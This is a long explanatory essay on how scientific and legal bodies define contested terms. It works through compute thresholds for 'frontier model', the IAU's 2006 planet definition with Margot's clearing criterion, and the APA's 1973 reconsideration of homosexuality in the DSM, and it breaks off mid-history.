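# How technical bodies and regulators define contested categories, from "planet" to "AI agent" and "frontier model"

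## What a definition has to do when a rule depends on it

Scientific unions, professional associations, standards bodies and legislatures sometimes have to fix an exact meaning for a word that people use loosely and disagree about. The International Astronomical Union did this for "planet" in 2006. The American Psychiatric Association did it for "mental disorder" in the 1970s, during a dispute over whether homosexuality was one. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. Since about 2018, governments have been trying to write legal definitions of artificial intelligence and of two categories within it, "agents" and "frontier models". Agents are roughly AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human direction, and frontier models are the most capable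 models of their time.

A small error in a definition does little harm in a dictionary, but when a rule depends on the definition, the error can make a company file reports that nobody needs or let a dangerous product escape an inspection that lawmakers designed for it. Errors can also spread from bill to bill. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for American legislative staff, describes drafters who copy definitions of AI from one bill into another, often whole, even when the bills have very different goals. The handbook's premise is that no single correct definition of AI exists and that the right choice depends on what the definition is for.

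### Reporting a meaning and laying one down

The philosopher David Hitchcock explains in *Definition* (2020) that a reportive definition is a hypothesis about how people already use a word, so usage can refute it. One dictionary defines a clock as a device that measures time and shows it with hands on a dial or with displayed figures. That entry is too broad, because watches fit it and people do not call watches clocks. A stipulative definition sets how people are to use or read a word in some setting. When a contract states that "business day" means any weekday except bank holidays in New York or New Jersey, no fact about English could make the clause false, though it could still be foolish. People also define words to argue, as when someone insists that marriage is by definition between a man and a woman. A committee that redefines a public word usually does some arguing too, even if it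 doesn't mean to.

Stipulating a definition takes authority, which an author has within their own book and the FBI has over the police departments that send it crime figures. According to Hitchcock, a scientific society's naming committee mostly lacks this authority, because it can recommend a term but cannot make journals print it. Similarly, the astronomers' union cannot make schoolteachers stop calling Pluto a planet.

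Even a body with the authority to define a term should care how the public uses it, partly because readers carry the old meaning into the new text. Psychometricians call a test "reliable" if it gives consistent results, but a parent who hears that the school's maths test is reliable will conclude that it is a good test. Robert Ennis, whose work Hitchcock builds on, named this effect impact equivocation. The definition also has to serve the purpose of the rule, which lawmakers or judges usually framed with the ordinary word in mind. In 1954 the US Supreme Court held segregated schools unconstitutional but gave no easy test for identifying one. A school superintendent later defined segregation as more than 80% of a school's pupils belonging to a given minority race. He could choose the number, but he could hardly have picked 99%, since a handful of white pupils would then have cleared a school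 that anyone would call segregated. Hitchcock notes that a critic could attack even 80% as too high.

Philosophers call this mixed kind of definition an explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes it as one that keeps some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest, to find a "good thing to mean" by the word for a particular purpose. A definition of "planet", for example, must include Jupiter, but the definer has some freedom to decide whether it includes Pluto.

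### Borderline cases

That room exists because ordinary words have borderline cases, which competent users of the word can neither clearly include nor clearly exclude, even when they know all the facts. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) gives the example of whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall, a question with no absolute answer. Measuring the man again will not help. Many other questions are hard only because somebody lacks a measurement or a record that would settle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness uses the term "absolute borderline case" only for cases that stay open whatever anybody finds out.

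Égré analyses "tall" as meaning something like "of a height above *t*", where speakers leave the value of *t* open and a rule-maker can set it. Other words are vague in a way that a number alone does not fix. Psychologists have found that people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that the same person will answer inconsistently. People are unsure which features make something a vehicle and how much each one counts, so a drafter has to choose the features before a number can help. Legislators have mostly treated "frontier model" as a word like "tall", but "planet" and "agent" are more like "vehicle".

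### Sharp lines and open standards

Suppose a town wants people to drive carefully past a school. It can set a threshold, which is a fixed value on a measurable scale, such as a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour. Drivers then know in advance what is allowed, and a camera can enforce it. But the limit catches a careful driver doing 32 on an empty road at midnight and misses a driver doing 29 through a crowd of children. The town can instead use an open standard and forbid unsafe driving. A sensible judge would then decide both cases correctly, but neither driver could be sure of the verdict beforehand.

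*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) analyzes this trade-off in terms of cost. Rules typically cost lawmakers more to create because their content must be settled in advance. With a standard, the expense comes later and falls on the people who must guess how it applies to them and the courts that judge what they did. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A sharp rule therefore tends to be worth its cost when many people face the same question repeatedly. By that reasoning, frontier AI is a less obvious candidate for a purely numerical rule than road traffic, because it has few developers and each decision involves very large sums. But a developer about to spend those sums has a strong interest in knowing its legal position first.

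The exact position of any threshold is arbitrary. For some years the World Bank set the extreme poverty line at $1.90 a day in 2011 prices, although living on $1.91 was hardly different. The Bank's researchers still had reasons to choose a figure near $1.90, because they based it on the national poverty lines of very poor countries. Critics of a threshold often show only that the exact point lacks a justification, which is true of every threshold. A more serious objection is that the threshold is far too high or too low, or that it uses the wrong scale.

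### Proxies

Definitions are always at risk of measuring the wrong thing, because often nobody can measure the property that a rule is about. Drafters then use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for that property. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for work in the previous four weeks. Looking for work is the proxy, but most users of the figure care about who wants work and doesn't have it. People who have given up looking are not counted, even if they would take a job tomorrow. This is under-inclusion, missing cases that the makers of the rule had in mind. Someone who applies for one job a month with no wish to be hired is counted, which is over-inclusion, catching cases they did not have in mind. Hitchcock thinks statisticians can meet these objections by publishing other figures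 next to the headline one, such as the share of the population in the labour force. That is harder to do in a law, because a company either owes the duty or does not.

For advanced AI, the usual proxy is the amount of computation used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that this proxy substitutes computation for capability and then capability for risk. Either substitution can fail without the other. The proxy is practical because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, and good tests are hard to build even then.

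A proxy can also become less accurate over time. According to the same paper, American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. As hardware improved, ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting the American computer industry. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little or nothing. For AI, the paper's main concern is that the threshold will become under-inclusive, because better algorithms will let developers build highly capable models with less computation than it requires.

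### Who decides, and how

How a body decides on a definition affects both the wording and how many people have to follow it. The astronomers' union put the planet question to a vote of the members present at a general assembly. A vote settles the matter on a known date, but it doesn't show that the definition is good, and members who were absent tend to point this out. The Open Source Initiative's board made its decision after a public consultation. The psychiatrists' trustees also made the decision themselves, but opponents then forced a referendum of the membership on it.

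Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization work through committees of experts appointed by national bodies. The committees seek consensus, which means that no important party keeps up a serious objection, even if not everyone agrees. This favours wording broad enough for all sides to accept. Companies can ignore the resulting standard unless a law or contract requires them to use it.

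Legislation binds people directly, and it is slow to make and change. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act was published in July 2024, and lawmakers had already amended it by 2026.

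Legislatures therefore often leave the detail to an agency. In the United States, an agency that wants to write or change a binding definition generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. It may then have to defend the definition in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of "small electric motor", a term that Congress had defined without settling every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy specified that the term covered motors of between a quarter of a horsepower and three horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower is not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department's reasonable reading. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, so judges would now more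 likely decide for themselves which reading fits the statute better, unless Congress had clearly told the agency to define the term.

Agencies also issue guidance, which is quicker to produce but has less legal force. The European Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025. They are not binding, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the Act differently should expect to have to defend its reading.

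### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as an addition or multiplication. It measures the amount of computation, not its speed.

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token; the training program then adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what this costs. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the product to a running total, which comes to about two operations per parameter for every token. To find out how each parameter should change, it works backwards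 through the model, and this takes roughly twice as much again, or four operations. The sum is six, which gives the estimate

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The formula leaves a few things out, chiefly part of the computation for "attention", the step in which a model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, also ignored attention, because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute in the models it covered. Researchers still use the estimate. *UberWeb* (2026) applies it to a list of open models, and the results show that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train.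 That is more than twice as much as Llama-3.2-3B, which is nearly double its size but was trained on only 9 trillion tokens.

Even N, the parameter count, needs a definition. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that store the model's vocabulary, while a later, equally influential study, Chinchilla, counted them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of their network, and for these *UberWeb* counts only the parameters active for each token. Using the total would overstate the compute, perhaps several times over.

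Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, avoids that last difficulty, because every token passes through the whole model. It is far from the frontier of late 2026, but Meta published the numbers that the estimate needs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need about 1,200 years to complete that many.

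The result falls between two legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 is presumed to have "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. American statutes on frontier models start at 10^26, so the same model is in the European category but not the American one. The formula is rough, but that makes no difference here, because the true figure would have to be 2.6 times as high, or less than a third as high, to move the model across either threshold. For a model estimated at 9.5 × 10^24, the attention step that the formula leaves out could be enough to put it over the European threshold.

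The science also provides little basis for choosing between the lines. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, by about 11% for each tenfold increase when developers use the compute efficiently. Their models were much smaller than Llama 3.1, and prediction error is a poor guide to danger. But if the curve stays smooth at larger scales, it has no jump at 10^25 or 10^26, and a legislature that picks either number is in the same position as the superintendent with his 80%.

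## The astronomers' definition of a planet, 2006

Until 2006 astronomers had no formal definition of a planet and seldom needed one. Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930, and for the rest of the century textbooks listed nine planets. Pluto was an odd one, with only about one twenty-fifth of Mercury's mass, which astronomers calculated from the orbit of Pluto's moon Charon, found in 1978. From the 1990s telescopes began to find other icy bodies beyond Neptune, in what is now called the Kuiper Belt, and some had orbits much like Pluto's. In 2005 a team led by Mike Brown found Eris, which is slightly smaller than Pluto across but about 25% more massive, according to National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026). If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris was not, and nobody knew how many more such bodies there were.

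Something similar had happened after 1801, when astronomers found Ceres between Mars and Jupiter and took it for a planet. By 1851 the list had grown to 23 planets, most of them small bodies in the same region, and astronomers started to catalogue these separately as asteroids. This time the decision fell to the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world's largest professional organization for astronomers, which also names celestial objects.

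### Two committees and a draft with twelve planets

The IAU first gave the question to a working group of 19 specialists under the British astronomer Iwan Williams. The group came up with three possible tests, based on whether enough people call an object a planet, whether it is large enough to be round, and whether it is large enough to make other objects leave its orbit. Perek (2006), in *The IAU Resolutions on Planet Definition*, reports that the group agreed on the science but not on what he calls social and cultural issues, such as the status of Pluto. The IAU then appointed a second committee of seven. Its chair, Owen Gingerich, was a historian of astronomy, and one member, Dava Sobel, wrote popular books on the history of science. Under its terms of reference, the committee had to suggest a course of action that balanced the scientific facts against the need for the public to accept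 any change.

The committee's draft appeared on 16 August 2006, after the IAU's general assembly in Prague had begun. It defined a planet as any body that orbited a star, was neither a star nor a moon, and had enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape. That kept Pluto and added Ceres, Eris and Charon, for a total of twelve. The draft treated Pluto and Charon as a double planet because both circle a point in the space between them. Another dozen bodies were candidates pending better measurements, and Brown estimated that at least 53 known objects probably met the definition and that a full survey would find more than 200.

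Supporters liked the draft because it relied on a physical property, roundness, rather than a committee's judgment. Many astronomers who study orbits disliked it. In a straw poll of one subgroup on 18 August, 18 people supported the draft and more than 50 opposed it. The opponents preferred a proposal by the Uruguayan astronomers Gonzalo Tancredi and Julio Ángel Fernández, under which a planet had to be by far the largest object in its local population. Geologists objected to the committee's proposed name for Pluto-like planets, "plutons", because they already used that word for masses of rock that have solidified underground. After two heated open meetings on 22 August, the executive committee gave way. It limited the definition to the Solar System and added a condition about a body's dominance over its surroundings.

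Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, blame this scramble on the secrecy before it. The committee had not let other astronomers review its work, and the IAU sent the proposal to reporters, under embargo, before its members saw it. Even the IAU's resolutions committee received the draft only a few days before the assembly, according to the minutes in the IAU's *Twenty Sixth General Assembly* (2008).

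### The vote

Members voted on four resolutions on 24 August, the last day of the assembly, by holding up yellow cards. Under the union's statutes, each resolution could pass with a majority of the members present.

| Resolution | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5A | Defines "planet", "dwarf planet" and "small Solar System body" | Carried by a large majority, with no count |
| 5B | Would have put "classical" before "planet" in 5A | Rejected, with 91 in favour and no count of those against |
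| 6A | Makes Pluto a dwarf planet and the prototype of a new category | Carried, 237 to 157, with 30 abstentions |
| 6B | Would have named that category "plutonian objects" | Rejected, 186 to 183 |

Resolution 5B would have added one word, calling the eight large bodies "classical planets". Dwarf planets could then have counted as another kind of planet, so this was the last chance to keep Pluto as a planet. The resolution was rejected, and a dwarf planet is therefore not a planet, despite its name.

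The 424 members who voted or abstained on 6A made up 4.3% of the union's 9,785 members. (The IAU's (2006) press release from the same day gives 17 abstentions, which would make the total 411.) More than 2,500 astronomers took part in the Prague assembly, so most attendees did not vote either.

### The three criteria

Under Resolution 5A, a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". A dwarf planet meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Everything else that orbits the Sun, apart from moons, is a small Solar System body.

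The first condition limits the definition to our own solar system. The second requires hydrostatic equilibrium, which means that a body's gravity has pulled it into a nearly round shape. A small asteroid can have any shape because its gravity is too weak to overcome the strength of its rock. The size at which a body becomes round depends on its composition. The August draft suggested a diameter of about 800 kilometres, but Brown objected that icy bodies become round at somewhere between 200 and 400 kilometres. The final resolution gives no figure and leaves borderline objects to a later IAU procedure.

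The third condition is based on how planets grow. A body that is massive enough gradually sweeps up the smaller objects near its orbit or flings them away. Earth has done this, but Ceres still orbits among the asteroids and Pluto among the bodies of the Kuiper Belt.

A footnote to the resolution lists the eight planets by name. The list has been useful because some planetary scientists have pointed out that Mercury and Venus may be slightly out of hydrostatic equilibrium, and would then fail the second condition if it were read strictly.

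### Why "cleared" caused the trouble

Only the third condition kept Pluto out, and the resolution does not specify how wide the neighbourhood is or how empty it must be. If "cleared" means empty, no body in the Solar System qualifies as a planet. Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, pointed out that some 10,000 asteroids orbit near the Earth and about 100,000 more share Jupiter's orbit. Pluto itself crosses Neptune's orbit.

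Defenders of the definition reply that the large planets control these objects. Jupiter's gravity holds its companions in place, and Neptune's gravity keeps Pluto to two orbits of the Sun for every three of Neptune's, which prevents them from colliding. But this argument describes dominance, which "cleared" expresses poorly. Members in Prague discussed returning to an earlier phrase, "dominant body", before they approved the text.

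The astronomers could also have set a numerical threshold. Stern and Harold Levison had published a measure of dominance in 2002, and in 2006 Steven Soter proposed that a planet should have at least 100 times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone. Margot and his co-authors attribute the lack of a figure partly to a well-meant wish to make the definition easy for the public to understand. Haste probably contributed too, since the condition was added to the text two days before the vote.

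### Margot's formula

Soter's test requires an inventory of a body's neighbours, which astronomers cannot make for distant systems. *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (Margot, 2015) instead calculates how massive a body must be to clear its zone in the time available, regardless of what is in the zone now.

Each time a small object passes a planet, the planet's gravity slightly raises or lowers the energy of the object's orbit. These kicks add up as a random walk, so a change twice as large takes about four times as long. The object has to move a certain distance from the planet's orbit, which Margot measures in Hill radii. One Hill radius is roughly the distance within which the planet's pull on a small object outweighs the disturbing effect of the star. A more massive planet gives stronger kicks. A planet far from its star has a longer orbit and therefore delivers them less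 often. When Margot set the clearing time equal to the time available and solved for mass, he obtained the minimum mass a planet needs:

M_clear = C^(3/2) × M^(5/8) × (t / 110,000 years)^(−3/4) × a^(9/8)

M_clear is in Earth masses, M is the mass of the star in Suns, and a is the distance from the star in astronomical units (au), where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The two constants are choices. For C, the width of the zone in Hill radii, Margot uses 2√3, or about 3.5, which is the region from which a growing planet draws its material. For t he uses the time that the star spends burning hydrogen steadily, 10 billion years for the Sun. In the Solar System the formula then reduces to

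M_clear ≈ 0.0012 × a^(9/8)

Dividing a body's actual mass by this minimum gives its "planetary discriminant", Π. A body with Π of 1 or more is a planet.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Distance (au) | Mass needed (Earth = 1) | Π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 0.0012 | 810 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 1.5 | 0.0020 | 54 |
| Ceres | 0.00016 | 2.8 | 0.0039 | 0.040 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 39.5 | 0.077 | 0.028 |

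Pluto would need about 35 times its present mass to clear its orbital zone. The Earth has so much more mass than it needs that it could clear its zone in around a million years. Because the test is whether a body can clear its zone, a planet keeps its status when an asteroid crosses its orbit.

Mars has the lowest value of the eight planets and Ceres the highest of the other bodies that Margot lists, and the two differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The same eight bodies would therefore pass if the threshold were 0.1 or 50 instead of 1. They would also pass with different constants. Widening the zone to five Hill radii raises the required mass by a factor of about 1.7, and allowing only a tenth of the Sun's lifetime raises it by a factor of about 6, but Mars would pass even with both changes. The exact threshold is as arbitrary as any other, but no known body in the Solar System is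 close enough to it for the choice to matter.

Roundness has no such gap. Margot, Gladman and Yang plotted 62 bodies and found that those of intermediate or uncertain shape cover about two orders of magnitude in mass, so any cutoff on that scale would fall among many doubtful cases. This is a good reason to prefer dominance if the aim is a clean division, but it doesn't show that dominance is the property scientists should care about. A geologist who studies volcanoes on round worlds may have no use for it. The gap in dominance has also been observed in only one planetary system. Every exoplanet (a planet of another star) that Margot could classify passed the test easily, but he acknowledges that today's instruments may miss the bodies that would fail.

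### The proposal of 2024

Margot returned to the question with Brett Gladman and Tony Yang. They ran clustering algorithms, which sort objects into groups by similarity, on the largest bodies in the Solar System. When they sorted 35 bodies by the size of their orbits, the moons fell into one group and the bodies that orbit the Sun into another. They then removed the moons and sorted the remaining 18 bodies by Π, and the eight planets separated from the rest. Margot, Gladman and Yang call this analysis dispassionate because nobody trained the algorithms to exclude Pluto. But people chose the properties, and an algorithm given only orbits and masses could not have grouped bodies by their geology.

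They offered two definitions that would apply to planets around any star. The first keeps the structure of the 2006 text but replaces its vague terms with numerical criteria: the formula for M_clear, with the same clearing time for every system, and a minimum mass of 10^21 kilograms instead of roundness. It also sets an upper limit of 13 Jupiter masses, above which a body can fuse deuterium, and requires a planet to have less than about one twenty-fifth the mass of the object it orbits.

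Under the second, much shorter definition, a planet orbits one or more stars, brown dwarfs (bodies between planets and stars in mass) or stellar remnants, and has a mass between 10^23 kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. Pluto has about an eighth of the minimum mass, while Mercury has more than three times as much as the minimum. Anyone who knows a body's mass and what it orbits can apply this test, but the paper acknowledges that the test is less closely tied to physical principles.

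Margot and Gladman submitted a resolution based on the first version to the IAU between December 2023 and February 2024. UCLA announced in *Scientific definition of a planet says it must orbit our sun* that Margot would present the proposal at the general assembly that August. By March, however, the union appeared to have decided against publishing it for comment and a vote, and Margot and Gladman expected no meaningful action before the next assembly, in 2027. Other researchers have taken up the ideas. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025), for instance, discusses the argument that a definition of "planet" does not need a separate figure for roundness. As of June 2026, the IAU showed no sign of wanting to reopen the matter, according to *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t* (Pearson, 2026).

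### The objections

Critics attacked the turnout at once. Within five days, more than 300 planetary scientists had signed a petition against the definition, not far short of the number who had voted. Some defenders answer that 400 people are a large enough sample of 9,000, but the voters were those who had stayed to the last afternoon, not a random sample. A better reply is that Resolution 5A passed so easily that nobody counted the votes, so a larger electorate would have reversed it only if its views were quite different. They might have been, and the IAU could now find out through electronic voting, which it has since introduced.

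The restriction to the Sun is harder to defend, with about 6,000 exoplanets now known. In 2018 an IAU commission adopted a working definition for them, with the 13-Jupiter limit and one-twenty-fifth ratio that Margot and his co-authors later borrowed. Its minimum mass is the standard "used in our Solar System", but the 2006 resolution gives no such figure. In July 2026, according to National Geographic, astronomers reported a gas world almost as large as Jupiter orbiting a brown dwarf, which in turn orbits a star. They were not sure whether to call the gas world a planet or a moon. Under the shorter 2024 definition it would be a planet, provided its mass is within the limits.

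Stern and many other planetary scientists reject the whole approach. They prefer a geophysical definition, under which a planet is any body in space massive enough for its own gravity to make it round but not massive enough to start nuclear fusion, regardless of what it orbits. Stern complains to Pearson that under the IAU's rule identical objects are planets or not "just based upon their ZIP code", and that the Earth would lose its status if it were in the outer Solar System.

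Margot's formula supports him in principle. Under it, the Earth would stop being a planet beyond about 380 au, nearly ten times Pluto's distance. Pluto would have a Π of about 1.8 and count as a planet if it circled the Sun alone at the Earth's distance. Margot replies that scientists often name things by where they are. Molten rock is magma below the ground and lava above it, and an asteroid becomes a meteorite when it lands. The shorter definition of 2024 avoids most of the difficulty because Pluto is too light to qualify at any distance. Location would still matter for moons. Jupiter's moon Ganymede exceeds the minimum mass and fails to qualify only because it orbits a planet.

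Moons are also the main difficulty for the geophysical side. In *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet*, Brown (2026) argues that anyone who admits Pluto on geophysical grounds must also admit the Moon, which is round, has had volcanoes and is 50% wider than Pluto. By one count that Brown cites, they would also have to admit one asteroid, 17 moons of the outer planets and between 10 and 200 bodies in the Kuiper Belt. Stern accepts this and is happy to have more than a hundred planets. Margot, Gladman and Yang object that such a scheme hides how much it matters what a moon orbits, because Io would have no active volcanoes if it orbited the Sun instead of Jupiter.

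Brown also suspects the motives of those who favor the geophysical definition. He told Pearson that nobody talked about it until Pluto was no longer classified as a planet. That is an overstatement, since the IAU's draft definition of August 2006 used roundness as the test, although it excluded most moons.

In 2018, the planetary scientist Philip Metzger and several colleagues, including Stern, challenged the claimed precedent for the decision on Pluto, that nineteenth-century astronomers had stopped counting asteroids as planets because they shared a crowded belt. Metzger's group reviewed two centuries of publications and concluded that scientists had kept calling asteroids planets until the 1950s, and stopped when they learned how much asteroids differed geologically from the large planets. In a 2022 paper, Metzger and others argued that astronomers after Copernicus had also counted moons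 as planets, and that the practice of excluding them came from popular usage.

If Metzger's group is right, Brown cannot cite 500 years of common usage against the geophysical definition, at least where scientists are concerned. The history is a weaker objection to the IAU's choice of criterion, because the IAU was setting a meaning rather than reporting one, and the gap in dominance exists whatever astronomers called Ceres in 1850. Metzger's group also holds that scientists should settle such words gradually, through their publications, and never by a vote. Brown said something close to this in August 2006, when he compared "planet" to "continent", a word that geologists use without a strict definition.

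### Who uses the definition

The IAU has kept to its decision. It gave Pluto the number 134340 in the catalogue of minor planets, and in 2008 it chose the name "plutoid" for dwarf planets beyond Neptune. Most schoolbooks now list eight planets. Many researchers who study orbits or other planetary systems use some version of the dominance criterion, though they don't much like the official wording. Kevin Michael Hoy, a doctoral student in Chile, told National Geographic that people appeal to the IAU definition but that he doubts anyone is "really a big fan".

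Planetary scientists, who mostly study these bodies as geological worlds, often ignore the IAU's definition. Pearson cites research from 2018 which found that they were still not using it. *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (Cooper, 2026) quotes Paul Byrne, who studies planetary surfaces and calls Pluto, Ceres, Eris and the other dwarf planets simply planets. Stern told Science Friday in 2026 that most of his colleagues had "walked away" from the IAU's decision, though he gave no count. The IAU cannot enforce the definition, so they lose nothing by ignoring it.

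In April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he wanted Pluto to be a planet again and that NASA was working on papers to reopen the discussion, according to Scientific American's *NASA chief Jared Isaacman hints at campaign to make Pluto a planet*. Smithsonian magazine reported that it was unclear which papers he meant, and NASA did not answer when the journal *Nature* asked.

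## Homosexuality and the American Psychiatric Association's definition of mental disorder

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, the list of diagnoses that American psychiatrists use. The first edition (1952) classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second edition, DSM-II (1968), moved it to the category "sexual deviations". Neither edition defined mental disorder in general.

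Listing homosexuality as a mental disorder affected people's working lives, whereas astronomers could have left Pluto's status open with little effect on anyone. *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (Bayer, 1987) describes how the Defense Department refused security clearances to openly homosexual people because they supposedly had a mental illness. New York's taxi commission wanted one gay driver to have a psychiatric evaluation twice a year to prove that he was fit to drive.

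### Protests at the annual meetings

Gay activists and feminists first disrupted the association's annual meeting in San Francisco in May 1970. They heckled a speaker who was describing aversion therapy, which was meant to suppress homosexual desire by pairing it with something unpleasant, then demanded to be heard. One doctor called on the police to shoot them. Afterwards Kent Robinson, a sympathetic psychiatrist, warned the organizers that protesters might break up the entire next meeting unless they had a place on the programme, and the organizers quickly agreed to a panel.

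The activists held their panel in Washington in 1971, but they also stormed a formal ceremony there. Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the federal government had dismissed in 1957 for being gay, seized the microphone and declared war on psychiatry. The 1972 meeting in Dallas was calmer. A masked psychiatrist calling himself Dr. Anonymous told his colleagues that more than 200 homosexual psychiatrists were attending the convention. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) identifies him as John Fryer and notes that he had good reason to fear for his career.

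In October 1972 protesters interrupted a conference of behaviour therapists in New York. Robert Spitzer, a member of the association's nomenclature committee, which was responsible for the DSM, was there. He had not met such activists before, and he agreed to get them a hearing with his committee and to organize a debate at the association's next annual meeting.

### What the evidence could show

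At the hearing on 8 February 1973, Charles Silverstein, from a counselling centre for gay and bisexual people, presented research that was largely new to the committee. It included Alfred Kinsey's surveys, which had found that homosexual behaviour was far more common than psychiatrists supposed, and an experiment by the psychologist Evelyn Hooker. Most psychiatric writing on homosexuality drew on patients or prisoners, but Hooker had set out to study men who were neither.

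In *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*, Hooker (1957) compared 30 homosexual men with 30 heterosexual men, paired by age, education and IQ. None was in therapy. Each man took several projective tests, in which people describe inkblots or make up stories about pictures and a psychologist interprets the answers. Two experts on the Rorschach inkblot test rated every man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted) without knowing which group he belonged to. Each expert rated 22 of the 30 homosexual men average or better, compared with 23 and 19 of the heterosexual men. A third expert rated the picture stories and also found no significant difference, although many of the stories revealed the man's orientation.

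Hooker then gave the two Rorschach experts the records in their matched pairs and asked them to pick out the homosexual man in each. One was right in 17 of the 30 pairs and the other in 18. Random guessing would average 15 correct, and would get 18 or more nearly one time in five.

The sample was not random, and Hooker had excluded five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed when she first met them, so her figures cannot show how common mental illness was among homosexual men in general. The two experts also gave the same rating in only 19 of 60 cases, which casts doubt on the test's reliability. But Hooker was examining the claim that homosexuality is always a symptom of severe disturbance, and she argued that a single healthy homosexual man is enough to refute it.

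She also saw that a psychiatrist could avoid her conclusion by accepting that these men were well in every other respect but maintaining that their homosexuality was itself the illness. Inkblot tests could not refute this claim, because the disagreement was now about what counts as an illness, and the association had no definition to check the claim against.

### Spitzer's test

At first Spitzer did not favour removing the entry, and he rejected a colleague's draft because it supported removal. His views shifted as he read the research, and in May 1973 he ran the promised debate in Honolulu, which drew almost 1,000 people. The activist Ronald Gold then took him, unannounced, to a social gathering of gay psychiatrists, some of whom wanted him thrown out because he could have ruined their careers. Spitzer wrote a proposal within about a month.

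A revised version appears in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). Spitzer began with statements he thought hardly anyone could dispute: many homosexuals were content and functioned well, others were unhappy with their orientation, and experts disagreed about the causes. He then proposed a general test, which homosexuality by itself did not meet: a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes subjective distress or regularly goes with "some generalized impairment in social effectiveness or functioning".

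Many psychiatrists believed that heterosexuality was the best way for a human being to function. Spitzer did not dispute this, but replied that if every failure to function optimally were a disorder, the manual would also have to list celibacy, racism, religious fanaticism and vegetarianism. He added that removing the entry would not mean that homosexuality was "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality. This allowed people who disagreed about homosexuality to support the same text. Louis Jolyon West, for example, strongly advocated the proposal but still thought that homosexuality usually came from a disturbance in development.

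Bayer stresses that Spitzer worked out the definition after he had decided that homosexuality did not belong in the manual. People often clarify a concept by starting from a case they feel sure about, so this order is less suspicious than it looks. A bigger problem was whether the definition fitted the other diagnoses. Spitzer admitted that mild forms of some other sexual deviations, such as voyeurism, might not meet it either. Opponents objected that a lack of distress can itself be a sign of serious illness. Within a year, according to Bayer, Spitzer recognized that the conceptual basis of his proposal was inadequate.

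### The votes of 1973 and 1974

Drescher writes that the nomenclature committee agreed with Spitzer. Bayer, in a more detailed account, writes that the committee never formally approved the proposal. Its chairman, Henry Brill, described the members as "completely divided" and suggested surveying a sample of the association's psychiatrists. Russell Monroe, who chaired the research council that considered the proposal next, called this ridiculous and said, "You don't devise a nomenclature through a vote." His council approved the change unanimously, chiefly because it normally deferred to its expert committees, although none of this committee's members considered himself an expert on homosexuality.

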